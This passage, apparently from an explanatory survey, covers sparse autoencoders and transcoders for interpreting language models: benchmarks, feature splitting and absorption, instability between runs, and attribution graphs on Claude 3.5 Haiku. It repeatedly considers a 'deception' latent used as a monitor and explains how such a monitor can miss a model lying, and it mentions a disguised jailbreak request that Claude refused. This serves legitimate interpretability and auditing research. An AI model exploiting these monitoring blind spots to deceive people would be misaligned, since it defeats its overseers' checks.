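The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents to achieve the same increase in loss. With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions caused less than 45 per cent of the ordinary SAE's increase in loss. The end-to-end versions took more than 11 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, compared with less than 5 for the ordinary SAE. But giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably improve it.

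Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since an SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions ought to preserve them better. A finding at layer 10 is more telling. The ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents related to a single direction in which activations vary a great deal, while the end-to-end SAE with the later-layer penalty had two latents in the same cluster. Braun and colleagues replaced the model's values in that direction, everywhere except at the first token, with values from other texts. The predictions barely changed, and less than for any of the other 29 high-variance directions tested. The ordinary SAE had apparently devoted hundreds of latents to something that the model hardly used.

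The purely end-to-end SAE learned latents that differed a lot between random seeds, and it disturbed the later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did. It also shrank activations. At layer 6, its output was typically about 31 per cent as long as the original vector, against 92 per cent for the ordinary SAE. This could happen because later layers rescale their inputs, so the shrinkage has little effect on the model's output. Training with the later-layer penalty made the latents consistent between runs and brought the later activations close to the ordinary SAE's. The resulting latents also scored at least as well on an automated test of interpretability. The version with the penalty looks like the better of the two methods, although Braun and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 small and a story-writing model with a million parameters.

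### Scoring an SAE

Researchers usually report L0, the average number of active latents, alongside a measure of how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. A common choice is the share of loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

"Loss with zeros" is the prediction loss after the researcher sets the whole activation to zero. This makes the model's predictions much worse, so almost any SAE looks good in comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3, zeroing the activation raises it to 11, and using the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.15. The SAE then recovers 7.85/8, or 98 per cent, of the lost performance.

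Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4's activations, scored 98.2 per cent on this measure. They considered the measure misleading and preferred one like that in Greenblatt's bet, the computing power needed to train an equally good model. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Greenblatt had asked for 75 per cent on a harder test.

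They also tried to measure whether latents are useful. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, they looked for the single latent that did best. They also removed latents one at a time, which changed an effective 10 to 14 per cent of the output scores, compared with 60 per cent for removing one number from the residual stream. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests.

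Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Tang and colleagues built synthetic data with known features and found dictionaries that had almost no error, even though none of their latents matched a known feature. Fixing some latents to known feature directions during training improved recovery considerably, but researchers often use SAEs because they don't know those directions beforehand.

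*SAEBench* (2025) combines many tests. Besides the usual sparsity and reconstruction, it measures how well a few latents can detect a concept, how well automatic explanations predict a latent's activity, and how often a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. Other tests check whether altering or removing latents can erase one piece of knowledge from the model, or stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue, without other damage. *CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, measures interpretability using contrasting examples.

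The results do not produce a single ranking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, reports that JumpReLU has given the best reconstruction at a given sparsity but, citing *SAEBench*, that such gains do not reliably carry over to practical tasks. It also warns that two runs of the same design can differ more than two designs do, and few comparisons have properly allowed for this.

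### How large dictionaries have become

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, all taken at a single point five-sixths of the way through the model. They used smaller runs to fit a formula that predicts reconstruction error from the total number of latents and the number active. With 32 active latents, the formula predicts an error of about 36 per cent of the variance for one million latents and 30 per cent for 16 million. If the formula continued to hold, the error would not fall below about 20 per cent, however many latents the SAE had in total. The researchers suggested that some of this remaining error might be unstructured noise, or structure that SAEs cannot capture.

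The improvement also requires much more compute. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times larger needed about six times as many tokens. Each token takes about 16 times as much compute to process, so the whole run takes nearly a hundred times as much. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

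Covering a whole model multiplies the computation needed by the number of places where researchers want a dictionary. Google DeepMind (2024) did this for its open Gemma 2 models in a release called Gemma Scope. The SAEs had hundreds of billions of parameters in total, and training them took about 15 per cent as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The company also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which it compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

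Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, is the most extensive open collection. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) lists SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. Both combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits with finding more useful concepts. Some span several layers, and InfoQ (2026) reports that these needed specialised software to stop the computation from growing faster than the number of layers.

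Gemma Scope 2 fairly represents the state of the art, though partly because of what companies publish. Outsiders cannot examine GPT-4 itself, and Barez and colleagues name the two Gemma collections as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters.

### Sharkey's list, two and a half years on

Sharkey divided the objective into five areas of work.

He asked for benchmarks, and *SAEBench* appeared in March 2025, a month before his year was up. Researchers can now compare SAEs on the same tests. He also wanted a principled way to decide when an SAE is good, which *SAEBench* does not provide because its scores conflict.

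Of the known defects, shrinkage is close to solved, and avoiding dead latents is now mostly a matter of careful training. End-to-end training works well against latents that the model does not use, at least in small models. Splitting, absorption and instability between runs remain, though researchers are still working on instability. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (ICML 2026) found that a small penalty on the SAE's weights made latents more consistent in Pythia-70M.

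**Choosing hyperparameters**, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, has become easier. TopK lets researchers set the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate falls with the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary 16 times larger needs a rate a quarter as high. Researchers can therefore tune small SAEs and extrapolate to larger ones. Still, Barez and colleagues say that finding the best design and settings can take a lot of time, and JumpReLU, which reconstructs best, needs the most tuning.

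There has been less progress on **making sparse coding more efficient**. Older methods search for the best set of latents separately for each activation, which is too slow for language models. An SAE's encoder instead computes them in one pass. Sharkey suspected that there was probably something more efficient than an SAE trained by gradient descent, and he did not want the field to settle too early. Better software and initialisation have since reduced waste, but the field has so far largely settled on SAEs and their close relatives, which the large open collections still use.

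**Attention** is the clearest failure. An attention block determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to copy from them. An SAE trained on the block's output can describe the copied information, but not why those tokens were selected. A single function may also be spread across several attention heads, just as a feature may be spread across several neurons. By 2024, Sharkey's collaborators had tried separating overlapping heads in a toy model and training sparse latents to reproduce the attention pattern. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still describe attention outputs as the least studied of the three usual places to train an SAE, and methods designed for attention as underdeveloped. According to Sharkey, that gap also delays the plan's next objective, a fully decompiled network.

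## The risks of treating learned features as the model's own

An SAE's latents belong to the SAE, not the language model, so a latent can help reconstruct activations without matching anything the language model uses. This matters most when someone relies on a latent for safety. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that fires on text about lying, labels it "deception", and monitors it while a model works. If the latent doesn't fire, the model may be honest, but there are several other possible explanations.

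### Splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting reduces the reconstruction error without using more active latents, and a large dictionary has enough extra latents to do it. Suppose a feature comes in two varieties, with activations (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). One latent pointing along (1, 0) covers both but leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each input. Two latents, one for each variety, leave no error, and each input still activates only one of them.

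Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting on a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, "starts with L" had split into one latent for lowercase l and one for capital L. They trained a classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

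Chanin and colleagues did not think splitting was necessarily a problem, since the narrower latents are easy to find and sometimes more useful. Our auditor would have to watch several latents instead of one, perhaps separate ones for flattery, false excuses and invented sources. Labelled examples of each kind would help the auditor find them.

### Absorption

Absorption does more harm, because it leaves holes in a latent that looks complete. The token "short" has two features here: it starts with S, and it is the word "short". Give these features perpendicular directions *s* and *t*, each with strength 1. The activation for "short" is then *s* + *t*, while "sun" has *s* without *t*. An SAE with two latents for these features can use them in two ways:

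| Dictionary | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | Sum of strengths on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | "starts with S" | "starts with S" and "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| With absorption | "starts with S" | "short", whose direction now includes *s* | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct these features exactly, but the one with absorption needs only one active latent for "short" and has a smaller L1 penalty. The encoder can easily keep the general latent inactive on "short". If that latent responds to the pattern *s* − *t*, its activation is 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

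The saving adds no reconstruction error only because "short" always starts with S. If *t* sometimes occurred alone, the absorbing latent would add an *s* that wasn't there, giving a squared error of 1. Chanin and colleagues checked this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

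The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead. Its direction overlaps with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies roughly the same amount of that information.

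To confirm this, the researchers ablated latents, setting them to zero to see what changed. On "short", ablating latent 1085 hurt the spelling far more than ablating any other latent. They also had a direction for "starts with S" from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Once they removed that direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

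Their absorption rate is the share of tokens the probe gets right where all the main latents are silent and a single other latent that overlaps with the probe has the largest effect by a clear margin. This probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones.

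Matryoshka training addresses the cause of absorption, because an early latent that fails to activate on "short" leaves an error in the reconstruction from the early latents alone. This should reduce absorption among the most general latents, but a "deception" latent may not be one of them. Chanin and colleagues warned specifically about latents meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour. If a narrower latent for, say, lying about test results has absorbed part of "deception", the general latent will not activate when the model tells that kind of lie.

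### No canonical dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether one dictionary size gives the right features and the others distort them. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no unit is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, the researchers moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Latents from the larger SAE with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added, because they carried information it lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to make reconstruction worse when added, because the smaller SAE already had similar ones,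 so the researchers replaced the similar ones with them instead. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure".

To test whether latents are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

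These compounds arise for the same reason as absorption. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the model computes colour and shape separately.

The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and some of its pieces are odd. "Android operating system", for instance, includes a piece for Californian cities. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so the same doubts apply to its pieces. The experiment is better evidence that large-dictionary latents are compounds than that the meta-SAE found their true parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for exploring a model,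 but an auditor who has checked every entry in one dictionary has not necessarily checked every feature of the model.

### Disagreement between training runs

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

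By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of them, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. Someone who used only the second SAE might never have known that an SAE could learn the first latent.

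Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pessimism is premature and that researchers should routinely measure and report consistency. Their measure, the average similarity of the matched pairs, reached about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The average can be this high even when a much smaller share of latents passes a strict threshold, and Song and colleagues had also chosen the training settings that gave each design its highest consistency. The two teams disagree more directly about which designs are stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

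Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for optimism. If every activation combines exactly *k* features, no two such combinations give the same activation, and the SAE perfectly reconstructs sufficiently varied data, then any two dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. TopK SAEs came close to this on artificial data with 16 features and 16 latents, reaching a similarity of 0.97 to the true features. But when the researchers gave the SAE 160 latents for 80 features, the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because the SAE had several good ways to use the extra latents. With 80 latents for 800 features, it was 0.60. Researchers can't match the dictionary size to the number of features in a real language model because nobody knows that number.

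Rare latents were the least consistent between runs. Those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. This is a problem for audits, because the behaviours that auditors worry about are presumably rare in ordinary text.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence of unstable latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones and tended to track surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one,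 and removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

A typical unstable latent matters little to how well a model predicts text. It could still matter for safety, because a feature that is important only once in a million tokens hardly affects average prediction loss. Gerasimov and colleagues also produced more stable dictionaries by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those most likely to reappear and briefly retraining. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method makes an auditor's findings easier to repeat, but it discards latents that appear in only a few runs.

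### Why training stops in different places

Training an SAE adjusts its encoder and decoder in small steps that reduce the loss. It may settle in a local minimum, where no small change reduces the loss further, even though a different encoder and decoder would have a lower loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the large number of local minima, since each random seed starts training from a different encoder and decoder.

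The theory by Tang and colleagues describes many of these hollows, which they call spurious partial minima. It covers groupings of true features in which each group has one latent and at least one group contains two or more features. If an encoder can produce such a grouping, the SAE has a setting at which the loss is above zero but changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower it. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten features into groups, and all but one put at least two features together. Encoders cannot produce every grouping, but the count gives a sense of how many wrong answers are possible.

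The same theory covers absorption. If one latent responds to all breeds of dog, the SAE can always move at least one breed to its own latent, leaving the "dog" latent to respond to the rest. Training can also stall with the latents arranged this way.

The proofs assume that features very rarely occur together, and they leave out the bias terms. Real training also adjusts the encoder and decoder at the same time, so it may escape some of these local minima. On Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues found that restarting dead latents led to a lower final loss, as they would expect if restarting helped training escape a local minimum.

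Their synthetic benchmark shows how much SAEs can miss even under nearly ideal conditions. It had 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. TopK SAEs closely matched 84.9 per cent of the features, with a similarity above 0.95, while ReLU SAEs closely matched none. Even when some latents were tied to known features, TopK SAEs missed about one in eight of the others. An auditor of a real model would have no list of true features that would reveal which ones were missing.

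### Features that are not single directions

SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature is one direction, but some features may need two or more. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents jointly represented the days of the week as a cycle.

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle. An SAE can reconstruct every point exactly from four latents pointing right, up, left and down, with at most two active at a time. If Monday is on the right and the days run anticlockwise, the latent that points right fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. If all four latents are rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise, the reconstruction is still exact with at most two active, but that latent now fires on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A researcher would label it differently before and after the rotation, although the model's representation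 has not changed.

Some of the disagreement between runs seems to arise this way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same low-dimensional region in every run. In their synthetic data, SAEs also recovered the region containing a group of features but not the features themselves. In such cases, an auditor who follows one latent may see only part of the region that recurs across runs, and replacing the SAE may change which part.

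In the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues list the unexplained arrangement of features among the limits of SAEs. They add the more basic limit that SAEs describe activations, not the mechanism that computes them. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore not explain how a model gets from one feature to the next.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

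SAEs also fail to capture part of each activation, and no latent describes what is left. Leask and colleagues measured this missing part for a series of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The last column compares replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction to replacing it with its average value, a harder test than the usual comparison with zeros.

| Latents | Squared error | Loss recovered, against zeros | Loss recovered, against the average |
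|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removed 58 per cent of the error, but each doubling helped less than the one before, and the last reduced the error only from 1.21 to 1.14. Gao and colleagues also found with GPT-4 that performance can decline seriously even when the loss recovered is 98 per cent.

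An SAE's reconstruction error comes partly from features it lacks. The SAE with 768 latents has none for "make sure". Its error averaged 3.29 on inputs where the larger SAE's "make sure" latent fired, and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose on those inputs, but only half as much. The same pattern held on average across the 657 latents that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error contains a model's representation of deception, the model could deceive someone without any of the SAE's latents firing.

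Researchers often add the residue back when they experiment on latents, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that inserting the SAE does not change the model's output. This is the right choice for measuring the effect of one latent, but it means the model still uses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

An SAE uses its latents for what is common in its training data, so one trained on web pages may have no latent for something that happens only when a model writes code or plans over many steps. Text from outside sources may also differ from what the model would write. Cho and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that training SAEs on text generated by the model made latents more consistent between runs. More data does not fully solve the problem either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "functional behavior does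 not guarantee feature reproducibility". For an audit, the most relevant text would come from situations in which the model might misbehave, but such text is hard to collect in advance.

### Latents from random networks

A clear label can seem like evidence that a latent belongs to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, so that the models had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. They scored each description by how well it separated tokens that activated the latent from tokens that did not.

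In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, descriptions of latents from the random networks scored fairly low. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as model size increased, and in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, their scores overlapped. In a control that assigned a new random vector to every occurrence of a token, scores fell to about chance.

A possible explanation for the control's result is that a random network still treats the word "short" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find an easily described latent that fires on "short". An accurate description of that latent is not evidence of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues also showed in toy experiments that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input, and may even strengthen it.

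A different measurement did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, latents fired on an increasingly wide range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect from more abstract features, while in random networks they still fired on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture learned computation in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of it. A "deception" latent with a high score might fire only on words such as "lie" and "trick", and so would not fire when a model deceives without using them.

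*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the SAE instead, fixing the encoder or decoder directions at random values in some SAEs while training the rest. These SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones at preserving the model's predictions. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly did about as well as a trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better. In tests that used five latents to detect a concept, the fixed versions scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower than trained SAEs. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions.

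### What an intervention can confirm

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activations, and on that view a latent's label is a hypothesis to test. A tool that misses some features and wastes some time on false leads can still be useful for discovery, because it can suggest things nobody had thought to look for.

Researchers can test such hypotheses by intervening on the model. If ablating a latent changes the model's behaviour as the label predicts, the latent carries something that the model uses. This addresses much of the worry about random networks, since a label that merely fits a pattern of firing would often fail the test. But ablation alone may not show which feature the model uses. Ablating latent 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short", and an extra test with the probe showed that the effect came from the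 S direction inside the latent. Without that test, the result could have suggested that the model spells the word using a feature for the whole word. To run the extra test, Chanin and colleagues first needed a direction for "starts with S" from labelled examples.

Interventions are also better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, because it is already at zero. How strongly a deception latent's inactivity counts as evidence against deception depends on how often the latent fires when deception does occur. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceiving a user, and that the latent never fires on honest behaviour. If the latent fires on 80 per cent of deceptions, its inactivity lowers the chance to about 2 per cent, but if it fires on only 40 per cent, the chance is still about 6 per cent.

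The auditor can estimate that catch rate only from known examples of deception, and the estimate may not hold for kinds of deception that those examples don't include. The auditor could also train a linear probe on the same examples. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE latent matched the probe.

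## Rewriting a network as sparse features and tracing its circuits

Sharkey's second objective, the decompiled network, was meant to show how a model gets from one layer's latents to the next.

In his recipe, researchers first train an SAE at every layer, preferably end to end. They then train transcoders, sparse networks that predict something other than their own input, to predict each layer's latents from the previous layer's. Once every step has a transcoder, the model can run without its original neurons.

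With a transcoder, researchers could read one latent's influence on another directly from the weights. Suppose the transcoder is a single matrix, and its entry linking a "Texas" latent to an "Austin" latent in the next layer is 0.8. Whenever "Texas" is active with strength 2, it adds 1.6 to "Austin", whatever the rest of the text contains. In the original network, the same influence passes through many neurons, and its size depends on which of them are active. Sharkey thought a transcoder built like an SAE might work better than a matrix, because it could also represent combinations of latents that act together. He hoped that developers of large models would eventually publish a decompiled version alongside each original, so that auditors would always have one to examine.

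### Transcoders, feature circuits and crosscoders

Most researchers took a shorter route. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse network to predict an MLP's output from its input, which combines Sharkey's two stages into one. A model can have one of these per-layer transcoders for each MLP. Every latent has an encoder direction, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which it writes back. An earlier latent's direct effect on a later one is

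strength of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction).

Suppose the earlier latent has strength 2 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and the later one has encoder direction (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two directions is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the earlier latent's effect on the later one is 2 × 1 = 2. The dot product is the same for every text, and only the strength changes. SAEs provide no such fixed number, because the MLP's nonlinear neurons lie between one SAE's latents and the next SAE's.

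Marks and colleagues (2024) still used SAEs but worked around this limit. They placed SAEs at many points in a model and used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected a chosen output, such as the preference for a singular verb over a plural one. The latents and connections with large effects formed what they called a sparse feature circuit, which could also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors. The circuit describes one behaviour on a set of examples, not the whole network.

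Separate dictionaries also repeat themselves. The residual stream carries information forward, so ten layers may yield ten near-copies of one latent. Crosscoders avoid this by using one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the idea with transcoders. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If *x*_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents there and the predicted MLP output are

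*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

*ŷ*_ℓ = *D*_1→ℓ *a*_1 + *D*_2→ℓ *a*_2 + … + *D*_ℓ→ℓ *a*_ℓ,

where *E* stands for encoder matrices and *D* for decoder matrices. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The largest had these properties:

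| Model | Latents | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their latents can write to many layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen latents activated more Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in layer 1. It also removed a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

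Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because each latent needs a decoder direction for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Academic groups can train transcoders for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, trained one with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100s.

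### The replacement model and its graph

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and called the result a replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers. They tested whether its most likely next token matched the original model's, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the result. Their best replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original on 50 per cent of these tokens.

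Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts that test how AI agents handle memory. That supports using the replacement to study those prompts, but agreement is much easier to achieve on them than on varied text.

A replacement that is wrong half the time cannot reliably explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation scaling factors, and the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The local model holds the attention patterns and scaling factors constant and adds the gaps back as error terms. If an MLP contributes 10 in some direction and the latents supply only 7, the error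 term supplies the other 3. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because of the error terms.

With attention and normalisation frozen, a latent's input is the sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error terms. An attribution graph shows the tokens, latents and error terms as nodes and each contribution as an arrow. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

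Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They first rescale the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these shares, *A*² gives the influence along two-step paths, *A*³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

They then keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and the arrows responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows.

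Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to influential nodes, so a node with some input from errors still gets partial credit.

Suppose the output gets 60 per cent of its input from latent P and 40 per cent from latent Q. All of Q's input comes from tokens, but half of P's comes from an error node. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1, P a weight of 0.6 and Q a weight of 0.4, so it is (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85.

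In one published graph, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With the cross-layer transcoder, completeness is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence on the answer traces back to errors. Per-layer transcoders have similar completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. *CLT-Forge* reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These higher scores come from different models and prompts, so they do not show that the method has improved.

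Pruning lowers the scores further, because the researchers count removed nodes as errors. For a prompt that ends partway through an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default settings cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered its completeness to 0.70.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities. After the researchers sorted the latents into labelled groups, the main path through the graph was as follows:

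1. The word "Dallas" activates a group of Dallas latents, which activate a Texas group.
2. The word "capital" activates a group for capitals, which activates a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capital cities.
3. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group.
4. The "say Austin" group raises the score of the token "Austin".

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

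These steps describe the replacement model, so the researchers checked them in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated California latents, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

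The California swap is strong evidence for the Texas step, since it produced the specific wrong answer that the graph predicts. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Some of the other agreement is weaker evidence, because their intervention method guarantees that certain direct effects on other latents will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also had to push latents well below zero, because setting them to zero often changed too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

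### How often the graphs explain an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful cases they published reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

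Error nodes can make a graph useless. In one test, researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

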